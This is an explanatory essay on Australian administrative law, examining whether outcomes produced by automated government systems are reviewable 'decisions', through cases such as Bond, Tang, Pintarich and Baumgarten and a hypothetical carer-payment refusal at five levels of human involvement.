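# Human involvement in automated government decisions and access to judicial review

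## What judicial review requires and how software takes part in decisions

Government agencies use software to help decide who receives a benefit, a visa or a licence, and in some programs the software issues the outcome without any official looking at the case. A person who thinks an outcome is unlawful can ordinarily ask a court to examine it, a process called judicial review. In Australia, the court's power to review an outcome often depends on whether there is a "decision", and lawyers disagree about whether an outcome that no human thought about counts as one. Alexandra Sinclair asked on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW whether administrative decision-making needs human cognition.

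An official who considers a machine's output and reaches a conclusion normally makes a reviewable decision, even if a computer found the records, summarised them or suggested the result. Whether there is a reviewable decision becomes more disputed as the official considers the output less, and is most disputed when no official considered it at all. Huggins (2021) points out in *Addressing Disconnection* that courts have treated a human mental process as a mark of a valid decision, while many automated decisions involve little or no human input.

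Automated decision systems are now common in government. The public sector in the Australian state of New South Wales has more than 275 AI and automated decision tools, according to iTnews (*More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*). The federal Attorney-General's Department found 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decision-making, including a social security provision dating from 2001 (*Use of automated decision-making by government*, 2024). Most of the federal systems are fairly simple, such as a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in the legislation. Many government systems also keep a person somewhere in the process, as Kazim and Tomlinson observed of Britain in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023).

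### Lawfulness, merits and the threshold

In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. In merits review, a tribunal or agency considers the case afresh to reach the best decision, and can replace the first decision with its own. Australia's main federal merits tribunal is the Administrative Review Tribunal, which took over from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal under a 2024 Act. Donnelly (2024) describes its approach as de novo (anew). According to the discussion paper chapter *Reasons for limiting judicial review*, a court's role is confined to identifying and enforcing the law that sets the limits of a power.

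A hypothetical claim illustrates the difference. Ms Hale looks after her father and applies for a carer payment. Under the governing Act, the head of the department must grant the payment if satisfied that the applicant provides constant care and has an income below $800 a week. Insurance payouts do not count as income. Ms Hale earns $520 a week from a part-time job. In the 13 weeks before she applied, her insurer paid her $9,100 for a written-off car. The department treats the payout as wages and averages it over the 13 weeks, which adds $700 a week and brings her assessed income to $1,220 a week. It therefore refuses the claim.

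A merits tribunal would read the bank statements and the evidence of care for itself, and it could grant the payment. A court would look for a legal fault in the refusal, such as a misreading of the statutory definition of income. If it found one, it would normally set the refusal aside and send the claim back to the department. If Ms Hale's only complaint were that the officer undervalued the hours she spends with her father, the court would ordinarily leave the refusal in place, even if the judge would have weighed those hours differently.

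Legal faults of this kind are the grounds of review. Section 5 of the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977*, or ADJR Act, lists them for most federal decisions in Australia. They include breach of natural justice (broadly, the right to a fair hearing), error of law, and a lack of evidence to justify the decision. They also include several misuses of power, such as ignoring a relevant consideration or applying a policy without regard to the merits of the particular case. Software could plausibly give rise to any of these faults.

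Before considering the grounds, though, a court must decide whether it can review the act complained of at all. The lawyers Johnson and Harradine (2024), in *The adequacy of judicial review*, treated this threshold question separately and saw it as the main difficulty. They saw a range of grounds on which someone might challenge an automated decision, but thought the prospects of meeting the threshold under the ADJR Act were "not promising". If the refusal Ms Hale received is not a "decision", a court applying the Act would not reach the definition of income, however plain the mistake.

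### What counts as a "decision"

The *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977* (ADJR Act) remains in force, and the Federal Register of Legislation lists a compilation dated 29 September 2026. *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* (Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) calls the Act the main mechanism for access to judicial review. It also notes that Australia has no federal human rights charter, so people affected by automation have to rely on ordinary administrative law more than Europeans do.

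Under the Act, an applicant must generally point to a decision "of an administrative character" made "under an enactment", which for most purposes means under federal legislation. Section 3(2) gives a broad list of examples, which includes refusing a licence and imposing a condition and ends with "doing or refusing to do any other act or thing". The Act does not define "decision" itself, so the courts had to supply a definition.

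They did so chiefly in the High Court of Australia's *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v. Bond and Others* (1990). The businessman Alan Bond controlled several companies with television and radio licences. After an inquiry into his conduct, the broadcasting regulator concluded that Bond would not be found a fit and proper person to hold a licence. On that basis, it found that his companies were no longer fit and proper either. Chief Justice Mason, with whom two other judges agreed on the point, held that a reviewable decision is one for which a statute provides. Such a decision will generally be "final or operative and determinative, at least in a practical sense", of the issue at hand. A conclusion reached as a step towards such a decision does not ordinarily qualify.

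The court could review the regulator's finding about the companies because the broadcasting legislation made that finding a precondition of suspending or revoking the licences. It could do so even though the regulator had not yet chosen between suspension, revocation and conditions. It could not review the finding about Bond personally because the legislation did not provide for such a finding, even though it was an essential step in the regulator's reasoning.

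Mason relied partly on the structure of the ADJR Act, which deals separately with recommendations and with conduct leading up to a decision. Those provisions would be largely redundant if every step were already a decision. He also worried that letting litigants challenge each intermediate conclusion would fragment and slow administration, and that reviewing findings of fact in general would give the courts much of the work that Parliament had assigned to the merits tribunal.

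Fifteen years later, the High Court of Australia's *Griffith University v Tang* (2005) narrowed the meaning of "under an enactment". The university had excluded Vivian Tang from its PhD program for research misconduct. She sued under a Queensland statute that used the same phrase as the ADJR Act, and her claims included a denial of natural justice. The joint judgment of three of the five judges restated the requirement from *Bond* and set two conditions. Legislation must expressly or impliedly require or authorise the decision, and the decision must itself confer, alter or otherwise affect legal rights or obligations. Tang's exclusion met only the first condition. Neither side relied on a contract, and these judges found that the exclusion had not affected any legal right of hers.

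Justice Kirby dissented, arguing that the majority had put a gloss on the statute that defeated its purpose of holding public power to account where it harms a person's interests. Kirby also pointed out that, because Tang lost at the threshold, no court had tried Tang's complaints about the fairness of the process, and none now would in that case.

The outcomes in *Bond* and *Tang* did not depend on who or what had reached the conclusion. A computer's refusal of a benefit can be final and can alter legal rights. The further requirement of a human mental process comes from a different line of cases, which the Federal Court of Australia applied to a computer-generated tax letter in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

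Other routes to judicial review are worded differently. Section 75(v) of the Australian Constitution lets a person seek certain orders against "an officer of the Commonwealth", that is, of the federal government, and section 39B of the Judiciary Act provides a similar route in the Federal Court. The joint judgment in *Tang* acknowledged that the restrictions from *Bond* do not apply to these routes. However, Johnson and Harradine doubt that a computer system could meet the definition of an officer, and in May 2024 they regarded the point as untested.

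### One claim at five levels of human involvement

Agencies often sort their systems into two groups. The New South Wales list that iTnews described separates "fully automated" systems, which make decisions, from "partially automated" ones, which offer predictions or recommend outcomes for a person to approve. These categories are too coarse for the legal question, because "partially automated" covers both an officer who spends an hour with a file and one who clicks "approve" without opening it. The state's Ombudsman warned that agencies sometimes wrongly assume a system does not count as automated decision-making if a human is involved at some point.

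The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission federal legislation, gives a more detailed list, covering software that matches data, summarises material, supports the decision-maker, recommends a decision or makes one. The Attorney-General's Department described several ways a person might handle the software's output. Together, these lists suggest five levels of human involvement, with the most at level 1. In each version below, Ms Hale receives the same refusal, based on the same mistake about the insurance money.

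1. The officer looks up records by computer. The system retrieves Ms Hale's bank statements and displays them without analysis. The officer does the arithmetic, takes the $9,100 for wages and refuses the claim.
2. The officer reads a machine summary. Software reduces 80 pages of documents to one, which includes the line "average income $1,220 a week" and leaves out the insurer. The officer trusts that figure, works out for herself whether the claim meets the conditions, and refuses it.
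3. The officer weighs a machine recommendation. The screen shows "refuse, income over limit" and a short explanation. The officer opens the file, considers the evidence, and agrees. She was free to disagree and had the time to do so.
4. The officer approves recommendations in bulk. Ms Hale's claim is one of 200 recommended refusals in a queue. The officer scrolls through the queue, selects them all and approves them in ten minutes, or three seconds per case. Nobody opens the file.
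5. The system issues the outcome alone. It calculates the income, applies the limit and sends a refusal letter over the name of the head of the department. No official knows about the claim until Ms Hale telephones.

Levels 1 to 4 produce machine-assisted decisions, and level 5 produces a fully automated one. At levels 1 to 3, a person considered Ms Hale's claim and reached a conclusion on it, so the refusal is ordinarily reviewable, including the mistake in it. At level 4, an official performed an act, but it is hard to say what she concluded about Ms Hale, and at level 5 nobody reached any conclusion about Ms Hale.

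The Attorney-General's Department instead drew the line according to whether a person completes the process. Its examples of automation that contributes to a decision without alone determining it range from data extraction to a recommendation that an official approves without doing any analysis of her own. Levels 1 and 4 therefore fall in the same category. This is a tidy way to organise a consultation paper, but much of the dispute is about whether it is the right way to answer the threshold question.

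The level depends on how a case is handled, not on the type of software. A simple formula can operate at level 5, while a complex machine-learning model can inform a careful officer's decision at level 3. The same recommendation tool might operate at level 3 when few cases are waiting and at level 4 when the backlog grows.

### The recommendation and the refusal

At level 3 Ms Hale might want to challenge both the machine's recommendation and the officer's refusal, but usually only the refusal is reviewable. The recommendation is a step along the way, in the sense of *Bond*, and the carer payment legislation does not provide for it. It also fails the test in *Tang* because it does not change Ms Hale's legal position. Her claim is still pending after the recommendation appears, and the officer can still grant it. The refusal, by contrast, disposes of the claim under a power that the legislation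 confers.

This limits Ms Hale less than it might seem, because Mason added in *Bond* that a court reviewing the final decision can also examine the reasons for it and the process behind it. If the software misapplied the definition of income and the officer adopted the result, the error is part of the refusal, and she can challenge it there.

There are exceptions. Under section 3(3) of the ADJR Act, where legislation provides for a report or recommendation before a decision, making that report or recommendation is itself treated as a decision. So if the carer payment legislation required a formal income assessment before any grant or refusal, Ms Hale could argue that the assessment was reviewable. A tool that the department installed for its own convenience would not qualify. She might also challenge "conduct" before the decision, for example if the department matched her bank records and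 gave her no chance to comment. But Mason confined conduct to matters of procedure, so she could not use this ground to challenge the reasoning in the recommendation.

A more ambitious argument relies on the words "at least in a practical sense". If officers accept 99 of every 100 recommendations, Ms Hale could argue that the department really determines claims when it makes the recommendation, and that the officer's agreement is a formality. *Tang* is an obstacle to this argument, because the refusal is still what affects her rights, however predictable it was. At level 3 she hardly needs the argument, because the refusal is open to review anyway. It would matter far more at level 4 if a court held that a three-second approval was not a decision. The Attorney-General's Department accepted as policy a version of the point, that some automated steps may influence the outcome so heavily that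 they should carry the same safeguards as a fully automated decision.

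## The view that a decision needs a human mind

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia applied a mental process test, under which a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion and an outward act to express it. A court applying this test might hold that a three-second approval is not a decision. Commentators often treat the case as an obstacle to reviewing automated outcomes, although Mr Pintarich wanted to hold the tax office to a computer-generated letter in his favour, not to overturn an automated outcome.

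### The letter to Mr Pintarich

Joseph Pintarich did not file his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 on time. On 10 November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement showing a debt of $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in general interest charge, which accrues on unpaid tax. Two weeks later his accountant asked the office to remit (cancel) all of the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who had legal authority to grant it in full. Celantano did not realise he had this authority, because an internal policy limited remissions by officers of his rank to $75,000.

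The two men spoke by telephone in early December. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that the office required the tax, which he put at $821,762.75, to be "paid in full whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he could pay by February 2015 "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

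Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and on 8 December the system sent out the resulting letter, which he had not read. It was in the name of a Deputy Commissioner and stated an agreement to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that was "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". On its face, the letter reduced the debt by about $318,000 and left Pintarich to pay only about $17,000 in interest. Celantano later testified that he had not expected the sentence about interest and could not explain it.

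Pintarich's bank lent him the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on the due date. Meanwhile the tax office kept sending him statements showing interest accruing. In February 2015 Celantano told the accountant that he was still reviewing the request for remission, and in May the office refused to remit most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90. After further requests it granted a partial remission in May 2016, partly because its own letter had led Pintarich to borrow. He asked the court to set aside this 2016 decision, arguing that the letter had already remitted the interest, so the office had no power left to make a less generous decision.

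### The two elements and their source

Justice Tracey of the Federal Court of Australia heard the case first and ruled against Pintarich in 2017. He thought it a "strained reading" to treat the letter as settling the whole debt. He also held that a decision to remit required Celantano to deliberate on the request, and that Celantano had not done so.

On appeal, the majority of a three-judge court, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, disagreed with Tracey about the letter. They thought its natural reading was that the lump sum would discharge both the tax and the interest. Pintarich still lost, because they held that a decision to remit interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of that conclusion. The letter might be the outward expression of a conclusion, but no official had reached one. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich until 30 January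 to pay, which the majority treated as a separate matter. He had not made up his mind about the interest, and nobody else was considering it. Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that a letter like this one is a decision even if it does not match what the officer had in mind.

The majority took the two elements from a statement by Justice Finn in *Semunigus v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (1999), a case about when a refugee tribunal had finished with a claim. A tribunal member signed his decision on 12 June 1998 and handed it to the registry staff. Later that day, before anyone had told the applicant the result, the applicant's adviser sent in further submissions. Finn held that the member had already made his decision, so the further submissions were too late. He said that making a decision involves "reaching a conclusion on a matter as a result of a mental process" and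 translating it into a decision "by an overt act" that gives it finality.

All three judges who heard the appeal in *Semunigus* accepted this statement, although they disagreed about how it applied to the facts. Later courts approved it too, including a 2017 bench on which Kerr sat. However, the dispute in *Semunigus* was about whether signing the decision and handing it over was a sufficient outward act. Nobody doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the case and reached a conclusion. In *Pintarich*, there was an outward act but no conclusion behind it.

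The majority acknowledged this difference, but explained only briefly why they used the statement anyway. They said it accurately captured what making a decision generally involves, and they saw no reason why it should not apply to remitting interest. They also had to address *Polo Enterprises v Shire of Broome* (2015), in which two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. A Western Australian appeal court held that when the shire granted one permit it also decided to refuse the other, even if no one had thought about the refusal. Chief Justice Martin said Finn's words did not mean that a decision requires mental engagement in every context. The *Pintarich* majority saw no conflict with their own approach, and accepted that Finn's statement "may not be applicable in relation to all issues".

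### Why the law might insist on a mental process

Legislation often gives a power to a particular person and makes its use depend on what that person thinks. The Commissioner could remit Pintarich's interest only if "satisfied" of certain things, for example that Pintarich had not caused the delay and had taken reasonable steps to limit its effects. Even the loosest condition required the Commissioner to be satisfied that remission was "otherwise appropriate". If no official considered any of this, it is natural to say that no official used the power, whatever the letter said. The majority noted that no evidence showed that Celantano was satisfied of any of the conditions. They thought this might be a further reason for their conclusion, but did not need to rely on it.

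Ms Hale's carer payment has the same structure, since the head of the department must be satisfied about the care she provides and about her income. Suppose an officer meant to ask her for more documents, but picked the wrong template and sent her a letter granting the payment. The department would have good reason to say that it had not yet decided her claim. Otherwise a clerical error could commit public money before anyone had considered the conditions, which the Act does not allow.

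The majority said that an agency seeking to disown a letter would usually need evidence that the letter did not reflect a conclusion someone had reached. In *Pintarich*, Celantano's note of the telephone call and his later emails supported his account.

Still, the argument from "satisfied" has a weakness. If an official had to be satisfied of something and was not, the decision is ordinarily unlawful, and a court can set it aside. That alone does not mean there was no decision. Treating it as no decision would have an odd result under a statute that allows review only of decisions. A court could examine the work of an official who considered half of the evidence, but not the outcome if the official considered none of it.

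An agency can also correct mistakes without relying on the test. In some circumstances it may treat a seriously defective decision as having no legal effect and decide again. Kerr pointed out that the Deputy Commissioner had chosen not to argue this about the December letter. The Deputy Commissioner had argued only that no decision of any kind was ever made.

The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair to Pintarich and could make people less sure of government letters, but said that the facts were "quite unusual" and that such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often". Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, doubted this, citing a journalist's list of 29 legislative provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that authorised computers to make decisions. The list is good evidence that automation was common, but it does not show how often a computer-generated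 letter differs from what the responsible officer meant. Celantano's evidence is more relevant. He said that the tax office had "hundreds of template letters around", and any of them could go wrong in the same way if officers did not read the results.

### What the court did not decide

A common claim is that *Pintarich* puts automated decisions beyond review. The Tax Institute (2018) said the court found that neither the letter nor anything before it was a decision "capable of review". *Actions speak louder than intent*, law firm Moray & Agnew's note on a later case, makes the broader claim that an automated communication cannot be a decision without an actual mental process. If that were the law, the refusal Ms Hale receives at level 5 would fall outside the ADJR Act unless other legislation provided otherwise.

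The court did not decide this. Pintarich never asked it to review the letter, which was in his favour. He sought review of the 2016 decision, which officials had made after considering his submissions, and the court reviewed that decision and rejected his argument about it. The letter mattered only because, if it was a decision to remit the interest, the office had already used its power. Both sides accepted that the office could not remit the interest without deciding to do so.

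Tracey had approached the problem partly through *Bond* and *Tang*, the High Court cases on reviewable decisions. The majority thought that cases about reviewability under the ADJR Act gave "only limited, if any, assistance", and Kerr agreed on this point. The majority also distinguished *Polo*, partly because it concerned the meaning of "decision" in review legislation, which they regarded as a very different issue. *Pintarich* is therefore weak authority for the claim that an automated outcome is not a "decision" under the ADJR Act.

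Pintarich needed the letter to be a legally effective remission, but a person who wants a court to set an outcome aside may need to show only a purported decision, meaning an act that looks like a decision but is legally defective. The majority did not consider whether the letter was a purported decision, since that would not have been enough for Pintarich to win.

The template turned Celantano's entries into a letter and did not assess whether Pintarich deserved a remission, so the case was not about software that decides claims, either. The court also left open whether some other area of law might have helped Pintarich. During the appeal he tried to argue that the letter formed a contract, or that it estopped the tax office (barred it from going back on a statement he had relied on). All three judges refused to let him raise these arguments so late, because the office might have called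 different evidence at the trial.

The broad claim therefore extends *Pintarich*, though a court could plausibly adopt it. The majority said that making a decision generally involves the two elements, and the ADJR Act does not define "decision". Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, warned that the tax office could now argue in other disputes that the mental process behind an automated letter had failed.

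But if the automated refusal of Ms Hale's claim is not a decision, the department has not yet refused the claim and still has to decide it. If an Act makes a debt depend on an official's decision, an agency could hardly collect the debt while telling a court that no official had made one. The argument is therefore much more useful to an agency that wants to withdraw a favourable letter, as the tax office did, than to one that wants its automated refusals to stand.

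### The test at the five levels

If a court used the mental process test, the refusal of Ms Hale's claim would be reviewable at levels 1 to 3, because the officer reaches a conclusion about the claim and the letter expresses it. The mistake about the insurance money would not change this, because the test does not require the conclusion to be correct.

Whether level 4 involves a decision is arguable. The officer who approves 200 refusals in ten minutes intends to refuse them all, unlike Celantano, who never meant to say anything about remitting interest. On a generous view, adopting the whole list is a mental process that ends in a conclusion about every claim on it. But Tracey had said that a decision-maker must turn his or her attention to the application and the reasons given for it, and the majority relied on his finding that Celantano had not done so. They also looked for a conclusion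 on the particular request, and would not infer one from Celantano's conclusion about the payment date. By that standard, the officer has reached a conclusion about the list as a whole, but perhaps not about Ms Hale's claim.

Level 5 fails the test because the outward act expresses no official's conclusion. Ms Hale would need legislation that treats the computer's output as an official's decision.

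*Pintarich* does not fit on this scale. Celantano telephoned the taxpayer, asked about his circumstances and took careful notes, so he was far more involved than the officer at level 4. The letter failed the test because it did not match his conclusion. A level 1 case could fail for the same reason if the officer did all the work herself and then sent the wrong letter without noticing. More human involvement makes it more likely that someone reached a conclusion, but it does not guarantee that the letter matches it.

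### How later courts have treated the test

Pintarich applied to the High Court for special leave, the permission he needed for a further appeal. Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018) reports that the court refused on 17 October 2018 because the proposed appeal had insufficient prospects of success. The refusal did not endorse the mental process test, because refusing leave does not make the lower court's reasoning a High Court precedent. Huggins called the refusal a missed opportunity to consider what counts as a decision when government relies on automation. A week later, senators questioned tax officials about the case. Campbell reported that one Deputy Commissioner agreed that it was "a bad look" and that the Commissioner said the office needed to revisit its templates.

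In *Amir v Director of Professional Services Review* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia held that "decision" in the legislation before it referred to the outward expression of the Director's state of mind, in a firm or irrevocable form, and did not focus on the state of mind itself. The Director, who oversees reviews of doctors' services, told her staff in an internal email on 4 April 2019 that she had decided to review Dr Amir, and notified him on 16 April. She referred him to a committee on 14 April 2020, and whether this was in time depended on which of the 2019 dates counted as the decision. The court chose 16 April, so the referral was in time.

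The facts were the reverse of those in *Pintarich*. The Director had made up her mind before she told Dr Amir, and the court held that this was not enough for a decision without an outward act. The court did not have to decide whether an outward act would be enough if nobody had made up their mind, so its ruling need not be read as a retreat from *Pintarich*, even though it sounds like one.

The most direct challenge came in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026). The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, can issue removal notices ordering platforms to take down seriously abusive material. One of its officers considered a complaint about Celine Baumgarten's post on the social media service X and concluded that it did not meet the statutory threshold. The officer also had no authority to issue a removal notice. She still sent X a "complaint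 alert" through the portal that X reserves for legal requests, and X blocked the post in Australia 73 minutes later.

Baumgarten applied for merits review of what she said was a decision to issue a removal notice. The regulator relied on *Semunigus* and *Pintarich* to argue that there was no such decision, because its officer had never concluded that she should issue a notice. The tribunal held that it could hear the case, and three judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously upheld that ruling.

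Chief Justice Mortimer and Justice Beach had no doubt that the officer had made a decision of some kind. She "went through a mental process and translated that into action" by contacting X. Whether it was a decision to issue a removal notice depended on the objective facts, including the portal she used and how X understood the message. Her intention was relevant but not decisive. They added that nothing in the *Pintarich* majority's reasoning was directly inconsistent with their own.

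Justice Horan agreed with them and gave further reasons for distinguishing *Pintarich*. A purported decision was enough for Baumgarten because the tribunal can review purported decisions, but it would not have been enough for Pintarich, who wanted to prevent a later, less favourable use of the same power. Horan added that the *Pintarich* majority had itself distinguished the cases about review legislation and had called the facts in *Pintarich* unusual.

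*Baumgarten* makes it harder for an agency to escape review by relying on what its officer privately intended. This may help Ms Hale at level 4, where the officer's click looks from the outside like a decision to refuse her claim. But the judges did not abandon the mental process test, because all three found that the officer had gone through a mental process, and Horan cited *Pintarich* in finding this. *Baumgarten* was also a merits review case, and the judges relied heavily on an older precedent about the tribunal's powers, so a court might not apply the same reasoning to judicial review under the ADJR Act.

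Commentators differ on how far *Pintarich* still applies. Moray & Agnew concluded that *Baumgarten* has not overturned it, but that lawyers should now treat it with caution. Boughey (2026) went further in *The Government is not the same as us*, arguing that if people would reasonably interpret an automated output as an administrative decision, it may not matter that no human turned their mind to it.

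She also suggested that Pintarich might have lost even on this approach, because it may not have been reasonable for him to think the letter dealt with his request about the interest. That is doubtful, since all three appeal judges thought the letter, read naturally in its context, meant that the payment would clear both the tax and the interest. Her main point is possible after *Baumgarten*, but the court did not decide it. Mortimer and Beach mentioned Kerr's discussion of decisions made without any human mental process, but said they did not need to consider such possibilities.

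## The view that a decision is what the agency outwardly does

Justice Kerr, dissenting in *Pintarich*, thought a court should identify a decision mainly by what an agency has done and how people would understand it, and much less by what the responsible officer had in mind. He would have allowed Mr Pintarich's appeal and held the tax office to its letter. Several legal academics prefer his approach to the majority's, largely because it could also cover outcomes that software produces without any official considering the case.

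### Kerr's test

Kerr accepted the trial judge's finding that the officer, Mr Celantano, never intended to remit the interest. He also accepted that making a decision usually involves the two elements from *Semunigus*, a mental process and an outward act. But he did not think a "boiler-plate statement" about the usual case could settle an unusual one. He thought the question was "fact and context specific", and that a court should ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the outward act "would be understood by the world at large as being a decision".

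Kerr answered both questions in Pintarich's favour. The Federal Court of Australia had evidence that the tax office gave Celantano the request for remission, and dealing with it was his ordinary work. He had legal authority to grant the request and appeared to outsiders to have it. He entered details into a template and meant a letter to go out. The letter was rationally connected to the request, and Pintarich had no warning that the office was still considering the interest. Kerr therefore considered the letter a decision, or at least a purported one, even though Celantano had not checked it and it did not express the decision he meant to make.

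Kerr imagined that Celantano had dictated his actual conclusions, received a typed copy with the wording of the December letter, and signed and sent it unread. Kerr thought the tax office could not disown such a letter by pointing to what Celantano meant, and he saw no difference when the mistake came from a computer template. The comparison is persuasive for *Pintarich*. But in both the imagined case and the real one, an official had dealt with the taxpayer and chosen to write to him, so the comparison is of little help with a letter that software composes and sends by itself.

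An official-looking document does not always amount to a decision. Kerr gave the example of a dog catcher who decides to issue a tax demand. A dog catcher so plainly lacks power over tax that the demand does not seem to have legal effect, so the recipient can safely ignore it, and it may not be even a purported decision. Celantano, by contrast, had authority over the request in front of him.

Kerr rejected the majority's view that the interest and the payment date were separate matters. The request to remit the interest was the only matter before Celantano, and giving Pintarich time to pay the tax was part of his response to it. Kerr also found it artificial for the tax office to disown the part of the letter about interest while accepting that the rest recorded a decision.

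### Defective decisions and unconsidered ones

People who seek judicial review usually complain that an apparent decision is invalid. Judges in those cases explain what distinguishes valid decisions from invalid ones, such as a fair hearing or a correct reading of the Act. Kerr thought these explanations were a poor guide in *Pintarich*, where the court had to identify what valid and invalid decisions have in common. An official who denies someone a fair hearing has still made a purported decision, and many purported decisions keep their practical effect until someone with a sufficient interest persuades a court to set them aside.

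By the same reasoning, an official's failure to think about a case could be a defect in the decision rather than proof that no decision was made. At level 5, Ms Hale could then complain to a court that nobody considered her evidence.

Kerr thought a purported decision was enough even for Pintarich, who wanted the letter to stand. The tax office had chosen not to argue that the letter was too defective to have any legal effect, and Kerr would not decide the appeal on that argument.

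Kerr relied on *Polo Enterprises v Shire of Broome*, the case about rival beach tournaments, to show that a decision need not follow from explicit thought. Cordingley's *Beach polo battle continues after tribunal decision* reported that the shire had granted the successful organiser permits for 2014 to 2017, and that a state tribunal held it had no jurisdiction to review the permits. A finding that the shire had also refused the other organiser gave that organiser a decision of its own to challenge.

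*Polo* only partly supports Kerr. The shire deliberately granted the first permit. Because the beach could not host both tournaments, this meant refusing the second applicant, whether or not anyone had thought about them. The case therefore shows that a considered decision can result in an unconsidered one, but not that a decision can exist when nobody has considered anything.

Kerr also pointed out that a decision can differ from what its maker intended. A court's order is a decision even if it fails to express what the judges meant. Courts can correct such errors under a "slip rule", which would have little purpose if an order containing a slip were not an order.

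Finally, Kerr thought more generally that the expectation that a decision involves a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. In his view, the legal idea of a decision could not stay static while the practice changed. He cited section 66 of the *Business Names Registration Act 2011*, under which a computer program's decision is treated as the agency's own. That section could also be evidence against his view, since Parliament may have included it because it doubted that the program's output would otherwise count as a decision.

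### What the scholars propose

Ng and O'Sullivan, in *Deliberation and automation* (2019), used *Pintarich* to ask whether an automated decision is a "decision" under the ADJR Act. They argued that the law needed either a flexible, modern reading of its existing principles or new principles. They criticised the majority's conception of a decision as too narrow to protect people's ability to challenge unlawful government action, in a passage that Huggins later quoted. Kerr's test is one way to read the existing principles flexibly, because it keeps the word "decision" and changes what a court looks for.

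A year later, with Moira Paterson and Normann Witzleb, they considered officials who use software to help them decide. Ng and colleagues wrote that a person who makes a decision with guidance or help from an automated system still makes a decision under the ADJR Act, even on the majority's test, because a human still deliberates. They also saw no difficulty under section 75(v) of the Constitution, provided that the person is a Commonwealth officer and makes the actual decision. On this view, the refusal Ms Hale receives is reviewable when an officer reads a machine summary or weighs a machine recommendation. But they assume that the officer really does deliberate, so their view does not settle whether a refusal is reviewable when the officer approves 200 of them in ten minutes.

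They were much more pessimistic about fully automated outcomes. They called Kerr's view "preferable", but thought the majority's test would probably exclude these outcomes from the ADJR Act and that the position under section 75(v) was uncertain. A court might still be able to review what an officer does in reliance on the software, such as deducting money from a pension after a computer has calculated a debt. This would help someone whose payments an officer reduces, but not someone like Ms Hale at level 5, if no officer acts after the software refuses her claim.

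Ng and colleagues also warned of a "perverse incentive" for agencies to avoid judicial review by automating. Their warning depends on the broad reading of *Pintarich*, and the incentive is weaker for refusals than for concessions that an agency might want to withdraw.

Their account of government practice suggests that automated concessions could be common. Some federal departments reported following a "golden rule", under which software may issue favourable outcomes but a human must be involved in unfavourable ones. The immigration department stated that a machine never makes an adverse visa decision. If agencies follow the rule, their fully automated outcomes are mostly grants, and the people who receive them have the most to lose if an agency can later say that nobody made a decision. The rule is harder to apply in tax and social security, where disputes are often about amounts and the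 same calculation can leave a person better or worse off than expected.

Huggins has made two slightly different arguments for Kerr's approach. In 2018 she argued mainly that people would lose confidence in government decisions if officials could retract what a computer-generated letter had told them. She also argued that the legal meaning of a decision should evolve to reflect how agencies now work. She noted that Pintarich had invoked the presumption of regularity, under which courts presume that an official who acts in the course of duty has met the conditions for acting. The presumption fits Kerr's view well because it means the recipient of a letter need not investigate what happened inside the agency. But evidence can displace the presumption, and the tax office had evidence from Celantano.

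In 2021 Huggins examined the gap between the legal test and administrative practice. Automation reduces the need for human input, so if the law makes human input a condition of review, courts will be unable to review more and more government activity. She preferred Kerr's approach because it lets courts take account of the many ways agencies combine people and software.

She was also warier than Ng and colleagues about officials who use software. An agency may intend a tool only to support its staff, but officials who trust the tool or lack time may end up rubber-stamping its output. She concluded that establishing how much a person contributed requires close scrutiny of the individual case. This is a good reason to distrust a general rule that a human somewhere in the process is enough. Under Kerr's test, though, a court could often find that there was a decision without measuring the human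 contribution, and would need that scrutiny mainly when deciding whether the decision was lawful.

Huggins identified a further gap in *Pintarich*. The majority's test required a mental process from Celantano, but no rule required him to check what the computer produced. Kerr's test does not fill this gap, because under that test an officer who sends a letter unread still makes a decision. Huggins argued separately that some automated decisions, particularly those that significantly affect people, need meaningful human review. This proposal concerns how agencies should decide, and a court could adopt Kerr's test without it.

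### Reliance, mistakes and correction

The best argument for Kerr's approach is that people act on official letters, as Pintarich and his bank did. Kerr observed that the majority's ruling might let the tax office put its own interests ahead of the bank's, although he did not base his decision on this because nobody had raised it.

Suppose the department's software grants Ms Hale's carer payment by mistake and sends her the usual letter. She gives up some paid shifts to spend more time with her father. Three months later the department finds the error. Under the mental process test, it could say that no official ever decided her claim. On Kerr's view, it has granted the payment and must find a lawful way to change the grant. She would not have to contest evidence about an officer's state of mind, which the department can give far more easily than she can challenge it.

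The obvious objection is that this view may bind agencies to software errors, even though no official was satisfied that the applicant met the conditions. Automation also multiplies mistakes. Huggins reports that the federal welfare program known as robodebt produced 20,000 notices of possible debts a week, whereas staff checking cases by hand had previously dealt with about 20,000 a year. A fault in a system that grants payments at that speed could commit a great deal of public money before anyone noticed.

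Kerr's reasoning offers some protection against this. The tax office argued that a remission of Pintarich's interest would have been irregular on its face. Kerr was prepared to assume that, if so, Pintarich and his advisers should have realised that the letter was legally not a decision. He rejected the argument because one of the Act's conditions for remission was so broad that a reader would have had no reason to doubt the letter. By contrast, if the software offered Ms Hale a carer payment of $90,000 a week, she could hardly claim to have believed the letter.

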